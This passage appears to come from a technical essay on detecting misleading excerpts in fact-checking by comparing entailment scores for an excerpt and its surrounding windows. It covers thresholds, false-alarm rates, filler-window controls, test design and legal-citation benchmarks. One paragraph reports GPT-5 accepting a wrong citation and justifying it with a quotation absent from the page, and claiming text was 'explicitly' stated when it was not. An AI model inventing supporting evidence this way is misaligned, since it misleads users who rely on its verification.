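The rarity of misleading excerpts also affects the choice of measure for tuning a threshold. Laban and colleagues used balanced accuracy because the share of consistent summaries in their datasets ranged from about 6% to 91%. Balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight however rare one of them is, so a threshold with 80% detection and 10% false alarms scores 85%, while one with 60% detection and 1% false alarms scores 79.5%. But if 30 of 1,000 excerpts are misleading, 65% of the warnings from the stricter threshold would be correct, compared with 20% from the other.

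A better method is to set the threshold from fair excerpts. Someone could run the check on 500 of them and choose the fall in score that only ten exceed. This gives a false-alarm rate of about 2%, plus or minus just over one percentage point. A person has to confirm that the excerpts with the largest falls are fair, because an unchecked sample of 500 might include about 15 misleading ones. These could account for all ten largest falls, which would set the threshold far too high.

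### More windows, more false alarms

Each extra window is another chance for a fair excerpt to flip. If four windows each have an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

In the example with 30 misleading excerpts, and with detection still at 80%, only about 12% of the warnings would then be correct.

Nested windows share most of their text, so their errors probably overlap, and the true rate is likely between 5% and 18.5%. Holding each window's rate to 1.25% keeps the total at or below 5% however the errors overlap. Another option is to require a flip in two neighbouring windows. If the errors were independent, only 0.7% of fair excerpts would meet this requirement, but a distracting sentence in *W*₁ is also in *W*₂, so the real rate would be higher. The simplest solution is to choose one window in advance and use the others only to locate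 the cause of a flip.

### Controls for distraction

No threshold can tell whether a score fell because of a correction or because of distraction. A few extra runs on each flagged excerpt can help. The controls below are mostly a matter of reasoning, though researchers have used similar devices in related experiments. Here are invented scores for the drug report:

| Premise | Entailment |
|---|---|
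| Sentence 2 (the excerpt) | 0.86 |
| Sentence 2 between two unrelated sentences | 0.74 |
| Sentences 1 to 3 (*W*₁) | 0.21 |
| *W*₁ with sentence 3 replaced by an unrelated one | 0.79 |
| *W*₁ with sentence 1 replaced by an unrelated one | 0.24 |

A *filler window* has the same length as the real window and keeps the excerpt in the same place, but unrelated text replaces the surroundings. Any fall in its score gives a baseline for the effect of added text. With *F*ₖ for the filler window, the baseline and the adjusted fall are

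*B*ₖ = *e*(*W*₀) − *e*(*F*ₖ)

*D*ₖ − *B*ₖ = *e*(*F*ₖ) − *e*(*W*ₖ)

The baseline in the table is 0.12, so subtracting it from the fall of 0.65 gives an adjusted fall of 0.53. If a fair excerpt scored 0.86 alone, 0.60 in filler and 0.58 in its real window, its baseline would be 0.26, and its fall of 0.28 would shrink to 0.02.

The bare excerpt's score cancels out of the adjusted fall, leaving a comparison between the wider window and a filler window of equal length. This addresses the criticism that widening the window changes the length as well as the evidence. A single filler window could be unusual, so it is better to average the scores of about ten. The spread of those scores also shows how much they vary by chance.

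Khan and T found that text resembling the evidence distracted a model more than office notices did. The sentences around an excerpt usually resemble the evidence, so filler from reports on other drugs would make a more realistic baseline than filler about the weather. However, the model might treat "the drug" in that filler as the one in the claim.

Another useful check is to run the filler without the excerpt, to see whether the model needs the evidence at all. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a test in which two language models judged 300 claims using only evidence written for other claims. The smaller model still reached a definite verdict on 43 claims, of which 63% were correct, and the larger on 21, of which 81% were correct. This suggests that the models were partly relying on what they had learned in training. If a model has learned in training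 that a claim is true, it may still label the claim supported when the text includes a correction.

Position can be tested with filler too.

 

*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* describes an experiment that placed the evidence at 11 evenly spaced points in contexts of four lengths, giving 44 combinations per model. The same design would show whether an excerpt scores lower in the middle of a window of filler text than at the window's edges. Shuffling an excerpt among its real neighbours is a bad idea, because "the difference" in sentence 3 has to follow the sentence it refers to, but the window can shift instead. If the verdict flips for the windows that contain sentence 3 (sentences 2–3, 1–3 and 2–4) but not for sentences 1–2, then sentence 3 explains the flip better than position does.

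Repeated scoring shows whether a verdict flipped only because of random variation near the threshold. An ordinary entailment model gives the same scores every time, so repeated scoring needs a source of variation. Steen and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the model in each run, and averaged the results of 15 runs. This alone improved their basic model by 0.8 points on average. Added to their other improvements, it raised the score only from 82.7 to 83.2 and took 15 times as much computation. Averaging reduces random variation but not consistent bias. If long premises always lower a model's scores, all 15 runs will show the same misleading drop.

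The last control is to remove the sentence that seems responsible and score the window again. It is better to replace the sentence with text of the same length than to leave a gap, because this keeps the window's length constant. In the table, replacing sentence 3 restores the score to 0.79, while replacing sentence 1 has almost no effect. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) describes a related experiment that compared models' performance with and without the key evidence in the document.

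Deletion identifies the sentence that changed the score, but the change may have been a mistake. If "The hospitals did not charge for meals" caused a false contradiction, deleting it would restore the support just as deleting a real contradiction would. So a person still has to read the sentence. Testing every sentence in a long window also makes it likely that one will seem responsible by chance.

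These controls are affordable because they apply only to flagged excerpts. With 121 warnings, ten filler windows each would take 1,210 runs. If that removed three-quarters of the 97 false warnings and a tenth of the 24 correct ones, about 47% of the remaining warnings would be correct, up from 20%. (Those removal rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.)

### What a fair test would need

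No published study seems to have tested directly how well a verdict flip detects misleading excerpts. Song and colleagues detected altered headline quotes with a different method, and Metropolitansky and Larson compared verdicts on shorter and fuller versions of a claim rather than an excerpt.

Their results show that two verdicts can match for unrelated reasons. For 7% to 10% of claims, both versions had support, but the evidence for the shorter version did not support the fuller one. In their example, the claim "Miller has been described as an architect" comes from a sentence about Stephen Miller's role in immigration policy, but a search might find a building architect named John Miller. Similarly, a window could undermine the excerpt but contain another sentence that supports the claim. Readers in a test should therefore judge whether the excerpt supports the claim when read in context,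 not whether the window as a whole does.

A language model could receive a similar instruction. In *MedSNIP* (2026), a model checks a medical statement once alone and once with the full answer it came from. The prompt tells the model to use the answer only to work out what the statement means, not as evidence. A model checking an excerpt would also have to take account of any correction to the excerpt.

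The test should compare misleading excerpts with closely similar fair ones. One way is to pair the same passage with two claims, since sentence 2 misleads only when the claim is about cause. Another is to change "the difference disappeared" to "the difference remained", which makes the excerpt fairer but barely changes its length or subject. A model that reacts only to length would do no better than chance on such pairs. But edited passages may be easier to classify than real ones, so the test also needs excerpts from a working system, labelled by separate groups of readers as described earlier.

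The excerpts used to choose a threshold should come from different sources than those used to test it. Li and colleagues note that, in their data, claims about the same paper could appear on both sides of such a split, which can make a system look better than it is.

A test with equal numbers of misleading and fair excerpts would also overstate how often warnings are correct. With 80% detection and 10% false alarms, 89% of warnings would be correct in that test, compared with 20% when only 3% of excerpts mislead. Researchers should therefore report the detection and false-alarm rates separately. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 2% to within a percentage point takes about 1,000 fair excerpts.

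### Comparison with a single reading

The check also has to outperform a simpler method, in which a model reads the whole passage once and judges whether it supports the claim. Metropolitansky and Larson's VeriTrail already judges sentences selected from an original source this way.

A hard flip from entailment occurs when the model judges that the excerpt supports the claim but the window doesn't. Running the same model on the window alone, with the same cut-off, would therefore catch every misleading excerpt that a hard-flip check catches. The hard-flip check may raise fewer false alarms, because it excludes claims that the excerpt never seemed to support. Checking for soft flips could catch more misleading excerpts, since a fall in the entailment score from 0.98 to 0.60 can indicate a problem without changing the verdict.

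Verma (2026) found in *Is this Citation on Point?*, a study of legal citations, that single readings are far from reliable. Fourteen model configurations each received a paragraph from a court opinion or legal brief, along with the text of the case or page it cited, and had to decide whether that text supported the point. Verma created errors by substituting a different case or by changing only the page number.

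The models caught 93–100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. In one example, a paragraph quoted a rule about reading statements in context, but the substituted page was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and justified it with a quotation that was not on the page.

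In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors that GPT-5 missed, its explanation described something as "expressly" or "explicitly" stated on the page when it was not. Among the missed errors where the paragraph contained a word-for-word quote, the quote was absent from the page 92% of the time, so ordinary text matching would have caught many of them.

Verma then tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a page merely because it was on the right topic. For court opinions, the results of four models were as follows, with *R* calculated from the two rates:

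| Model | Prompt | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations flagged | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Ordinary | 36.5% | 4.1% | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Stricter | 51.5% | 5.1% | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Ordinary | 56.3% | 11.0% | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Stricter | 67.7% | 13.7% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary | 55.5% | 11.6% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | Stricter | 68.8% | 16.9% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 60.6% | 34.9% | 1.7 |
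| GPT-4o | Stricter | 77.5% | 49.3% | 1.6 |

With the stricter prompt, every model caught more wrong pages but also flagged more valid citations. Of the 14 configurations, only Claude Opus 4.6 had a clearly higher *R* on court opinions. The prompt mostly worked like a lower threshold for raising an alarm. If 3% of excerpts were misleading, about three-quarters of the warnings would be false even with an *R* of 10.

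These figures are approximate, because some of the apparent errors may have been correct answers. Three legal analysts checked a small sample and agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. The task also differs from checking an excerpt against a wider window. A wrong page usually lacks the supporting words, while a window around a misleading excerpt always contains them. A model that accepts a page just because it is on topic would probably accept such a window even more readily.

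A fair comparison should use the best single reading, which may not be the one with the longest text. Huang and colleagues tried several ways of adding a cited paper's full text to its abstract, and adding only the sentences most similar to the abstract worked better than adding the text directly. The prompt could also offer a separate answer for claims that hold only when context is left out, as a prompt in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) does. In its example, a statistic is low this year, but the evidence omits that the same dip occurs every year. However, the paper reports that language models under-use verdicts that neither support nor refute a claim, even when the instructions allow them.
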